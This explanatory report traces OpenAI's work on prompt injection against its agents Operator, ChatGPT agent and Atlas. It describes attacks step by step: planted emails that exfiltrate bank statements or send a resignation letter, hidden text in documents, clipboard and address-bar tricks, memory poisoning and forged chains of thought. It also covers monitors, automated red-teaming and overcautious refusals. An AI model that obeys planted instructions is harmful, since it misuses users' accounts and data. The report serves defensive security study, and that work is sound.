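# OpenAI's work on prompt injection as a security problem for AI agents

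## What prompt injection is and how OpenAI described it, up to November 2025

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, and the model acts on them against the wishes of its user or developer. With a chatbot that only talks, the usual result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. The attack can do more harm when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) to carry out a task. OpenAI released a browser agent called Operator in January 2025, a more capable one called ChatGPT agent in July, and a whole browser, Atlas, in October, and it described the problem anew with each release.

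### One attack, step by step

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a post for the general public, gives a short example. A user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight and gives it access to the mailbox. The agent opens the messages and passes their text to the model. One message, from an attacker, contains text addressed to the agent that makes finding the user's bank statements look like a step in dealing with the mail. The model mistakes this for part of its task, searches the mailbox, finds the statements and sends them to the attacker. Security researchers call sending private data out to an attacker "exfiltration".

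The agent used its existing permission to search the mailbox and send mail, so the attacker didn't need a password or access to the user's computer.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a 2025 prompt injection attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers reported to the company. An email told ChatGPT to extract an employee's name and address and submit them elsewhere. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack succeeded in half of the attempts.

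### Why the model obeys

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes the input a model receives. It includes a system message with the application developer's general instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the outputs of tools, such as search results or the text of an email. Special markers separate these parts, but they all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model generates its next words from all of it. Nothing forces the model to treat one part as instructions and another only as information. The paper compares this to an operating system that runs every program, including those from strangers, with full control of the machine.

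In a direct prompt injection, someone, usually the user, types the attack into the conversation to override higher-ranking instructions from the developer or the system, for instance to make a translation service do something other than translate. In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in third-party content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, email or file. The bank-statement attack is indirect, and the user is its victim.

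The direct form came first, in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could follow an instruction inside a text it had been asked to translate instead of translating it. The model still followed the instruction after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. A day later, the programmer Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design.

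Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could redirect Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, when it read the page. They also foresaw the email case, in which an assistant reads instructions in a message, looks up personal data and emails it out. An assistant that can send email could also pass the attack on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

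### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI first responded by training models to prioritize instructions according to their source. In the instruction hierarchy proposed by Wallace and colleagues, system messages rank above user messages, which rank above tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the user asks it to become a gardening adviser. The first version was stricter about text from browsing or other tools, and required models to ignore every instruction in it.

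The researchers trained the model on two kinds of data. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, placed them at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. To produce attacks for this training, they also trained a second model to write injections into search results. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward, and rewarded the second model for confusing the target model.

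The researchers applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy data. Robustness improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. It improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranks in the system message worked much less well. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers acknowledged at the end of the paper that the models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

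Expectations were higher once the method reached a product. In July 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024) presented the model as the first to apply the hierarchy. BTW Media's *GPT-4o mini tackles the ‘ignore all previous instructions’ trick* quotes OpenAI's Olivier Godement agreeing that the method should stop this attack: "That's exactly it." Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the model and found little effect on common injection techniques. He concluded, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Security engineers use that term for a barrier they can rely on even against a determined attacker, and a trained preference is less reliable than that.

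By March 2026, when OpenAI published *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, its ranking of instructions had four levels: system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI gave several reasons why training a model to follow this ranking can go wrong. The model may understand the ranking but fail because the instructions are complicated. The second model that grades its answers can make mistakes. The model being trained may also learn that refusing nearly everything earns a good score. OpenAI then built simpler exercises that a short program could grade. Training on them raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95 out of 1, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86.

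### Operator, January 2025

Operator worked from screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, so anything visible on a page could carry an attack. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, reports a test on 31 prompt injection scenarios. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Instructions in the prompt alone reduced this to 47%. The final model, which was trained against such attacks, was susceptible in 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning.

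Each of the 31 scenarios had fooled some older version of the model, so the test measures how well OpenAI had fixed weaknesses it knew about. It gives little idea of how Operator would respond to an attack the company had not seen.

A monitor, separate from the model, watched the screen and paused the task when it detected a possible injection. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions (exercises in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses), a recall of 99%. Its precision was 90%, so one alarm in ten was false. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, roughly one in 300. If false alarms occurred at random, about one in ten 30-screen tasks would have at least one.

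After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a single day. Being able to update the monitor this quickly is a real advantage over retraining a model. The increase also suggests that 79% is the better guide to the monitor's recall on new attacks.

Two further safeguards relied on the user. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before taking any action with outside effects, such as sending an email. On a set of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. On sensitive sites such as email services, Watch Mode paused the agent whenever the user went inactive or left the page. OpenAI described these measures as speed bumps for attackers. Willison (2025) reported that they did not stop Rehberger, who in February got Operator to leak a private email address from a logged-in account.

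In May OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3, a newer model trained to reason at length. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported the new model's susceptibility on the same test as 20%, compared with 23% for the previous model. The test had 31 scenarios, so the difference was about one scenario. The addendum called the monitor, which had not changed, the "primary layer of defense".

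### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a text-only browser, a terminal and connections to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that its safeguards cut the risk significantly, but that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's because it has more tools and more users.

This time OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) split the test by type of attack. The figures below are the share of cases in which the model resisted without monitors or other safeguards.

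| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, artificial examples | 99.5% | no figure | no figure |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data that the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

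The bank-statement attack belongs in the bottom row because the agent has to find the statements. Attacks in that row succeeded a third of the time against the new model and a quarter of the time against the o3 version of Operator, which the new model was about to replace. The much better result in the top row, 99.5%, comes from examples that OpenAI generated artificially, and the other rows suggest that those examples were easy. These numbers can't be compared with Operator's earlier 23% because the test sets differ.

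It is hard to tell how much the other safeguards made up for this, because OpenAI described several monitors and filters but gave no performance figure for any of them. It did report that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that required it, and in all of those that involved a financial transaction. At launch, OpenAI also prevented the agent from using ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which an attacker might have tried to extract, and limited its terminal to fetching images and certain datasets from the internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users to give agents the minimum access a task requires, because attackers might trick the agents "in ways we can't predict", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*.

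### Atlas and the word "unsolved", October 2025

Atlas, which OpenAI has since discontinued, ran the agent in the user's browser, alongside sites where the user was already logged in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. Users could also run it in logged-out mode, without access to their accounts. OpenAI conceded in the post that the safeguards "will not stop every attack".

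Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, went further in a statement on X a day later. He wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would put serious time and money into exploiting it. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted the statement at length and welcomed its frankness. Stuckey's long-term goal was for users to be able to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague. For now, he recommended logged-in mode only for well-defined tasks on very trusted sites.

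Stuckey also pointed to Watch Mode, another safeguard. Willison tried it on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and on an online bank, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. His trial on two sites does not establish how often Watch Mode failed, but it is the only outside check of the feature from the first days of Atlas. Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that users were also posting demonstrations of attacks on the browser by then.

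### The post of 7 November 2025

Two weeks later, OpenAI explained the problem to ordinary users in the post that contains the bank-statement example. It classed prompt injection as social engineering, which means attacks that work by deceiving someone. Prompt injections trick an AI into doing something its user did not ask for, much as phishing emails and web scams trick people into giving away sensitive information. The harm can be mild, as when hidden text in a listing for a flat makes the agent recommend that flat regardless of what the user wanted.

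OpenAI's comparison to phishing is quite different from Willison's 2022 comparison to SQL injection. SQL injection is a programming fault with a known fix, while phishing has never had one and people manage it with filters, habits and limits on the damage. OpenAI wrote that it expected work on prompt injection to be ongoing, as with traditional scams.

The post then describes OpenAI's defences, starting with safety training. This training, which includes the instruction hierarchy, teaches the model to recognise injections and to ignore them or flag them to the user, though OpenAI called robustness of this kind "a hard, open problem". Automated monitors look for injections and block them, and OpenAI can update them quickly in response to new attacks. The monitors can also catch people who are still testing attacks on OpenAI's platform. Red teams inside and outside the company had spent thousands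 of hours specifically on prompt injection. Part of the search for new attacks was automated, and in December the company described the attacker model it had trained for Atlas. A bug bounty pays independent researchers who can show a realistic way to expose a user's data.

The remaining defences limit what a fooled model can do, but some would not help in the overnight email example. Link approval makes ChatGPT ask before it visits certain links, which helps to keep it off untrusted sites. Sandboxing runs programs in a closed-off environment so that they cannot make harmful changes elsewhere. Neither would stop this attack, because it uses only the mailbox. Logged-out mode gives the agent no access to private accounts, so it could not answer email at all. The confirmation prompt should appear before the agent sends the message with the bank statements, and it works if the user reads it. Watch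 Mode would keep the user at the screen while the agent works through the mail, but in OpenAI's example the user handed over the job because they had no time for it that morning.

Similarly, OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the access that the task needs, use logged-out mode where they can, check each confirmation carefully, and watch the agent when it is on a site such as their bank's. It also advises them to give specific instructions, because a request to review all emails and do whatever is necessary makes it easier for a planted instruction to pass as part of the job. OpenAI's own example starts with such a request. The company added that narrow instructions make attacks harder but do not rule them out. When Stuckey gave similar advice earlier, Willison objected that it was unfair to burden almost any user with such decisions.

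The post said OpenAI had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", although it expected them to invest in it. The company published no figures to support this, and it could only report attacks it had noticed. Even if the statement was accurate, it described only how few people were trying the technique. In the July tests, a third of the attempts to make the model fetch private data and hand it over had still succeeded against the model by itself.

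## Attacks on Atlas and OpenAI's automated attacker, October to December 2025

Security researchers began posting attacks on Atlas on 21 October 2025, the day OpenAI released it. Some of these attacks got the model to follow planted text, while others mostly exploited the way browsers and websites work. OpenAI was also searching for attacks itself, using a language model it had trained to find them. In December, OpenAI described how this automated attacker worked and published one of the attacks it had found.

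### What outsiders demonstrated

On launch day, a researcher who posts as P1njc70r put an instruction in a Google Doc in barely legible grey text. When asked to summarise the document, ChatGPT instead printed a short phrase the researcher had chosen. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that the news site The Register then repeated the attack successfully. This was an indirect prompt injection, because text in the document displaced the user's request, but its only effect was a wrong answer on the screen, and no data leaked. Rehberger, who had got Operator to leak an email address in February, told The Register that OpenAI's controls made attacks harder, but that carefully written web pages could still get Atlas to use its tools.

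A day later, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a video of an attack through the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text for pasting. Pliny had built a website where every button copied a phishing link, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025). If the agent clicked a button during a task, the link replaced whatever the user had last copied. Nolan reported that a user who later pasted the link into the address bar would land on a fake site that could collect passwords and one-time login codes. Pliny demonstrated the change to the clipboard but no theft, which would have required the user to paste the link.

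Strictly speaking, the clipboard attack is not a prompt injection. Pliny observed that the agent had clearly learned to recognise injections, but that a script on the page handled the copied text, so the agent never saw it. Training a model to resist malicious instructions therefore can't prevent this attack. The same trick works on a person who clicks the button, but with Atlas, the agent could click it without the user noticing.

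The security company NeuralTrust found a fault in Atlas's address bar, which accepted both web addresses and requests to the agent. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could disguise an instruction as a link with a small error in it. Atlas did not recognise the text as an address, so it treated it as a command from the user. Other browsers commonly run a web search on text that isn't an address, but Atlas sent it to ChatGPT by default, according to SC Media. The user had to paste the link in, perhaps after pressing a "copy link" button on the attacker's page. The instruction hierarchy does little to stop this attack, because the planted text gets the same priority as the user's own instructions. But the fault was in the design of one browser, and OpenAI could repair it by changing how the address bar handled broken links.

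LayerX, a browser security company, reported an attack that used cross-site request forgery, a long-known web flaw in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is already logged in. The forged request planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which carries information between conversations, and ChatGPT could act on them later. The flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser, but LayerX considered it particularly dangerous in Atlas, which kept users logged in to ChatGPT by default. According to an OpenAI help page quoted by Tangermann, the Atlas agent could not read or write memories. If so, the planted instructions would have reached ordinary chats but not the agent.

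Brave, which makes a rival browser, made the broadest claim. On the day Atlas came out, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". It demonstrated the problem on two other AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and Fellou. The attack on Comet hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to its model along with the user's question. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden text, but it sent a page's visible text to its model as soon as the user asked to go there, even without a request for a summary. Brave later added an attack on a third browser, Opera Neon.

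Brave did not attack Atlas. It argued that AI browsers have a common weakness because the attacks had the same cause. The browsers combined the user's request with text from the page, without a clear boundary, and let the model act on the result through the user's logged-in accounts. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. An agent that follows instructions in a forum comment can get around this policy by opening the user's bank website, because it is using the user's logged-in account. The Google Doc demonstration suggests that Atlas shared this weakness, but it does not show how often a more harmful instruction would have got past OpenAI's training and monitors.

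### How the automated attacker works

OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) announced a security update for the Atlas agent. OpenAI made the update after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections.

OpenAI had tried automated red teaming before. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one language model generates goals and a test of success for each, and another learns to write varied attacks that meet those goals. The paper's indirect prompt injections had simple goals, such as getting a model to mention a particular subject or answer in a different style.

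The new attacker had to get a browser agent to complete a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction. It works as follows:

1. The attacker thinks about how to reach its goal and writes a candidate injection.
2. It sends the candidate to a simulator, a separate system that plays out what the defender (here the Atlas agent) would do if it came across this text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the defender's reasoning and actions.
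4. The attacker studies the record, revises the injection and runs the simulation again. It can repeat this several times.
5. The attacker submits a final attack. Reinforcement learning uses the success or failure of its attacks to improve the attacker.

The attacker therefore improves in two ways. While working on an attack, it uses the result of each simulation to revise the attack, and OpenAI can give it more computing power to try more versions. Training then updates the model itself, so that it is better at writing the next attack from the start.

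The attacker can learn much more from the full record than from a pass or fail result. If the defender ignores a planted email, the record might show that it never opened the message, or that it read the instruction and decided the user would not want it followed. The attacker would need to change different things in each case.

The record also gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, because the company does not disclose the agent's full reasoning to users. An outside attacker has to work out from the agent's behaviour why an attempt failed. OpenAI also knows its own defences in detail and has a great deal of computing power, and it hopes that these advantages will let it find attacks first. They should speed up the search, but an outside attacker may need only one weakness that OpenAI missed. The search also covers only the kinds of attack that the attacker model tries. A model that looks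 for text that will mislead the agent would probably have missed Pliny's clipboard attack, in which the agent had no malicious text to read.

### Why OpenAI used reinforcement learning

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. One was that a harmful task such as a bank transfer takes many steps, and the attacker may learn only at the end whether the agent completed it. Researchers call this a sparse reward. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because it can use the final result to strengthen the choices that led to it, without anyone supplying a correct answer for each step.

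OpenAI also wanted to use the abilities of its most advanced models directly. The attacker is one of these models with further training, so it should get better at planning attacks as the underlying models improve. The same progress helps outsiders who use strong models to write attacks, so OpenAI may need these gains just to keep up with them.

The last reason is that OpenAI can scale up reinforcement learning with more computing power, letting the attacker make more attempts and learn from them. The company added that this resembles how human attackers adapt, by trying different strategies and keeping the ones that work.

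According to OpenAI, the trained attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated red teaming had produced simpler failures, such as a particular phrase in the output or a single unwanted tool call. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in external reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a later attacker and mentioned its precursors, but did not say whether the Atlas attacker was one of them.

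### The resignation letter

OpenAI illustrated the post with one attack that the automated attacker had found. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The instructions can sit below the email's signature, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* points out. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while doing this and treats its instructions as authoritative. It sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

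The example was a staged demonstration, but OpenAI presented the attack as a working exploit and used it to strengthen Atlas. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, however, calls the example hypothetical.

This attack would be difficult to stop with some of the measures OpenAI had recommended in November. The agent writes to the user's own chief executive rather than sending private data to a stranger, so a filter that looks for exfiltration might not flag the message. The user's request is also narrow, so it already follows OpenAI's advice to give agents specific instructions.

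OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email, which should have helped prevent the resignation. The company did not explain in the post why this safeguard failed, or say whether it was active in the demonstration.

The Decoder reported that after the update, the agent recognised the injection and asked the user how to proceed, as it should. But OpenAI had used this attack to improve the defences, so the result gives little idea of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar one.

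### From a new attack to an update

OpenAI calls the process behind the update a "rapid response loop". When Atlas launched, Stuckey had promised systems that would quickly detect and block attack campaigns. The automated attacker lets OpenAI start earlier, with attacks it has not yet seen anyone use.

When the automated attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI uses it in adversarial training to teach the agent to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task. The company gives priority to attacks that currently succeed. By the time of the post, it had shipped a model trained this way to all Atlas users.

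The records of successful attacks can also reveal weaknesses outside the model, such as a monitor that missed the injection or safety instructions in the agent's prompt that didn't cover the situation. OpenAI uses these findings to improve the monitors, the instructions and other system-level safeguards. Some of these fixes can be much faster than training a new model, as when OpenAI improved the Operator monitor in a day.

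The process can also start from a real attack. If OpenAI notices a new technique being used against its products, it can imitate it internally and strengthen its defences against it. This matters because the automated attacker will not find every kind of attack, and adversarial training covers only the kinds that somebody has found.

### What the evidence supports

OpenAI explained its method in some detail but published almost no measurements of how well it worked. It gave no success rate for attacks on the agent before or after the update, no figure for the "high-compute" training, and no results from tests by anyone outside the company. OpenAI had been more open about Operator in January, when it published the model's susceptibility with and without its defences.

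A useful test would have compared how often the old and new agents failed against attacks that OpenAI had left out of training. It would also have measured how often the new agent refused or interrupted harmless tasks, since earlier training on the instruction hierarchy had caused some needless refusals. The post is good evidence that the attacker could find at least one serious weakness and that OpenAI changed its product in response, but without those figures, readers can't tell how much harder Atlas became to attack.

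A test by Zenity, an AI security company, suggests that serious weaknesses remained. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that Zenity got Atlas to send phishing messages to a user's contacts and place an unauthorised order. Zenity told OpenAI in January 2026, and the problem was still unpatched when Zenity published its findings in August. SecurityWeek does not say which version of Atlas Zenity tested, so the attack may have worked only on versions from before the December update. The attack still went considerably further than the Google Doc demonstration, because it took harmful actions in a user's accounts.

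In presenting the update, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering on the web. This went further than Stuckey's October statement, which had called the problem unsolved but left open the possibility of a solution. OpenAI explained that the nature of prompt injection makes it difficult to give deterministic guarantees like those programmers have against SQL injection.

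In the same post, OpenAI said it was optimistic that the loop could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time". The two statements are compatible because attacks can become rarer and harder to carry out without disappearing. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Stuckey describing heavy investment in automated red teaming and rapid response as the way to stay ahead of attackers. Whether this is enough depends on how much longer attackers need to find a working injection after each update and how much they can gain from it. The word "continue" implies that the loop had already reduced the risk, but OpenAI had published no figures showing this.

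## Whether prompt injection can be solved: outside views and the case for limiting the damage

Two weeks before OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same view and explained it in more technical detail. Other outsiders have since debated how much training can help and how tightly developers should restrict what an agent can do.

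### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, set out the agency's argument in a post of 8 December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Prompt injection and SQL injection look alike because in both a program treats data as instructions. For example, a recruiter might use a model to score CVs, and a candidate might hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it.

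A database engine executes instructions, but it only stores data or uses it in a query. The known fix for SQL injection relies on this difference by sending instructions and data separately.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to put instructions ahead of data, or mark which text is data. According to David C, all of these methods try to add the distinction to a technology that does not make it, so it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

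This explains why developers have no guarantee. It is weaker evidence about how rare failures could become, since everything a model has learned to do reliably also comes from predicting the next token.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can fix this weakness in other programs, but they should assume that it will remain in a language model. They should consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and use ordinary code to limit those tools.

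The post includes a simple rule from a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's mailbox, so an agent reading that email should not be able to search it either. The rule would have stopped the bank-statement attack in OpenAI's example, but it would also have stopped the agent from looking up an earlier message to write a sensible reply.

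The NCSC also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. It warns against any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

Analysts at the research and advisory firm Gartner wrote that companies' security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Indirect prompt injection was one of their reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists others, including expensive mistaken purchases, passwords lost to phishing sites, and employees who tell the browser to complete their security training for them.

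A company that followed this advice would have avoided the attacks on Atlas. But OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026 and moved its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, so a rule about browsers may no longer cover them.

### A possible cause inside the model

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the missing boundary in language models' internal activity. Tags separate the parts of a model's input and give each part a role, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each kind of tag, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Since the text was identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the tags.

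They then gave the models text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output, as in an indirect prompt injection. In four models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76–88% that this was user text. The probability for tool output never passed 20%. The tags have some effect inside the model, but less than the style of the text, which an attacker controls.

To test whether this matters in practice, Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a secret file. They kept the malicious command the same but varied the text around it, for instance by adding a claim that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and in 70% of those where it scored the command as most like user text.

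Another of their attacks adds a forged chain of thought to a harmful request, imitating the model's own reasoning. The researchers tested it on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. About 60% of the attempts succeeded, although the models almost always refused the same requests without the forgery. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When the researchers reworded the forgeries to remove the model's usual style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

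Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising attacks they have seen in training. This fails on new attacks and can also interfere with legitimate requests. A model trained to treat requests to upload files as suspicious, for example, may resist when its user wants to upload one. A lasting remedy would have to make the model identify the source of a text, however it is written, from the tags, which only the provider controls.

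The researchers do not know how to train such a model, though they suggest that their probes could test whether a new defence produces one. Their account is still more hopeful than the NCSC's, because they describe a boundary that is too weak, while the NCSC sees none. They probed only four fairly small models, so the boundary may be stronger in larger ones.

### Why critics want guarantees

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison argues against relying on training and filters because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. When OpenAI described the overlapping defences in Atlas, Willison worried that they would create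 a false sense of security.

The security researcher Michael Bargury responded more harshly to the same statement by Stuckey a day later. He agreed that prompt injection resembles malware, but concluded that long lists of bad prompts would fail just as antivirus lists had, even if training built the lists into the model. Researchers can now generate working injections automatically, so there is always another one. He dismissed OpenAI's promise of a rapid response: "Blocking yet another prompt is not a defense strategy it's a PR strategy."

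Willison liked that promise. OpenAI runs the service for all its users, so it can watch for new attacks across all of them and reduce how long each attack works. The two men judge the promise by different standards. A fast response does nothing for the first victims, but it can greatly reduce the number of later ones.

Bargury wanted "hard boundaries", which apply regardless of the model's output. A browser could block the agent from using GitHub unless a person is watching. He admitted that a rule for a whole website is too broad, because it makes the agent less useful and tires users until they stop paying attention.

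*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that published defences look stronger than they are. Its 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich, Northeastern University, the red-teaming group HackAPrompt, the research programme MATS and the company AI Sequrity. Kai Xiao, one of the two from OpenAI, had also co-written the instruction hierarchy paper.

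Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get answers that a model should refuse). In their original tests, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero, but those tests used fixed collections of old attacks or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. Typically, a program proposed an attack, received a score for it, and used the score to write a better one.

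Attack success rates rose above 90% against most of the defences. These rates measure what an attacker can achieve after many tries, not the chance that a single attempt works. Two methods that emphasise the trusted text in a prompt had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search beat three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. Together, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

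The attackers in this study had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as seeing how confident a detector was in each verdict. The researchers also tested most defences in isolation, whereas ChatGPT combines a trained model with monitors and confirmation prompts. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks on ChatGPT would succeed, but they do justify distrusting a low attack success rate from a fixed test like the one OpenAI used for Operator.

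The paper does allow that training may help. Work on image recognition had shown that adversarial training makes models meaningfully more robust if it keeps generating new attacks against the current model, though only against the kinds of attack it generates. OpenAI's automated attacker was a step toward this, and GPT-Red, described in July 2026, trains attackers and defenders together.

Training may already have made models more resistant to prompt injection than the critics expected. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a test in which anyone could email an assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant used OpenClaw, a program for running an always-on personal agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model and a few lines of security rules. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets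 never leaked. Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection after the test.

However, the test was easier than most real work. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so the attackers got almost no feedback to help them improve. The assistant also did not have to do anything the emails asked, and after about 500 of them it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise.

### CaMeL: guarantees in exchange for freedom

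A developer who expects the model to be fooled can still decide beforehand what a fooled model will be able to do. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zürich, built a system called CaMeL on this principle in 2025. Willison explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and turns it into a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
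2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. The address came from an email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address is on the user's trusted list, it sends the message, and otherwise it asks the user.

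Willison himself had proposed the two-model design in 2023. The CaMeL paper pointed out a flaw in his version. An injection in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the message there without seeing the injection. Steps 3 and 4 deal with this flaw.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before any model reads that text. In OpenAI's resignation example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply. A program written from that request would contain no step for sending a letter to the chief executive, and no email in the inbox could add one, even if the model that reads the email is completely fooled. Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and the security expert Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering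 to Prompt Injection Security* that it "seems like an important advance".

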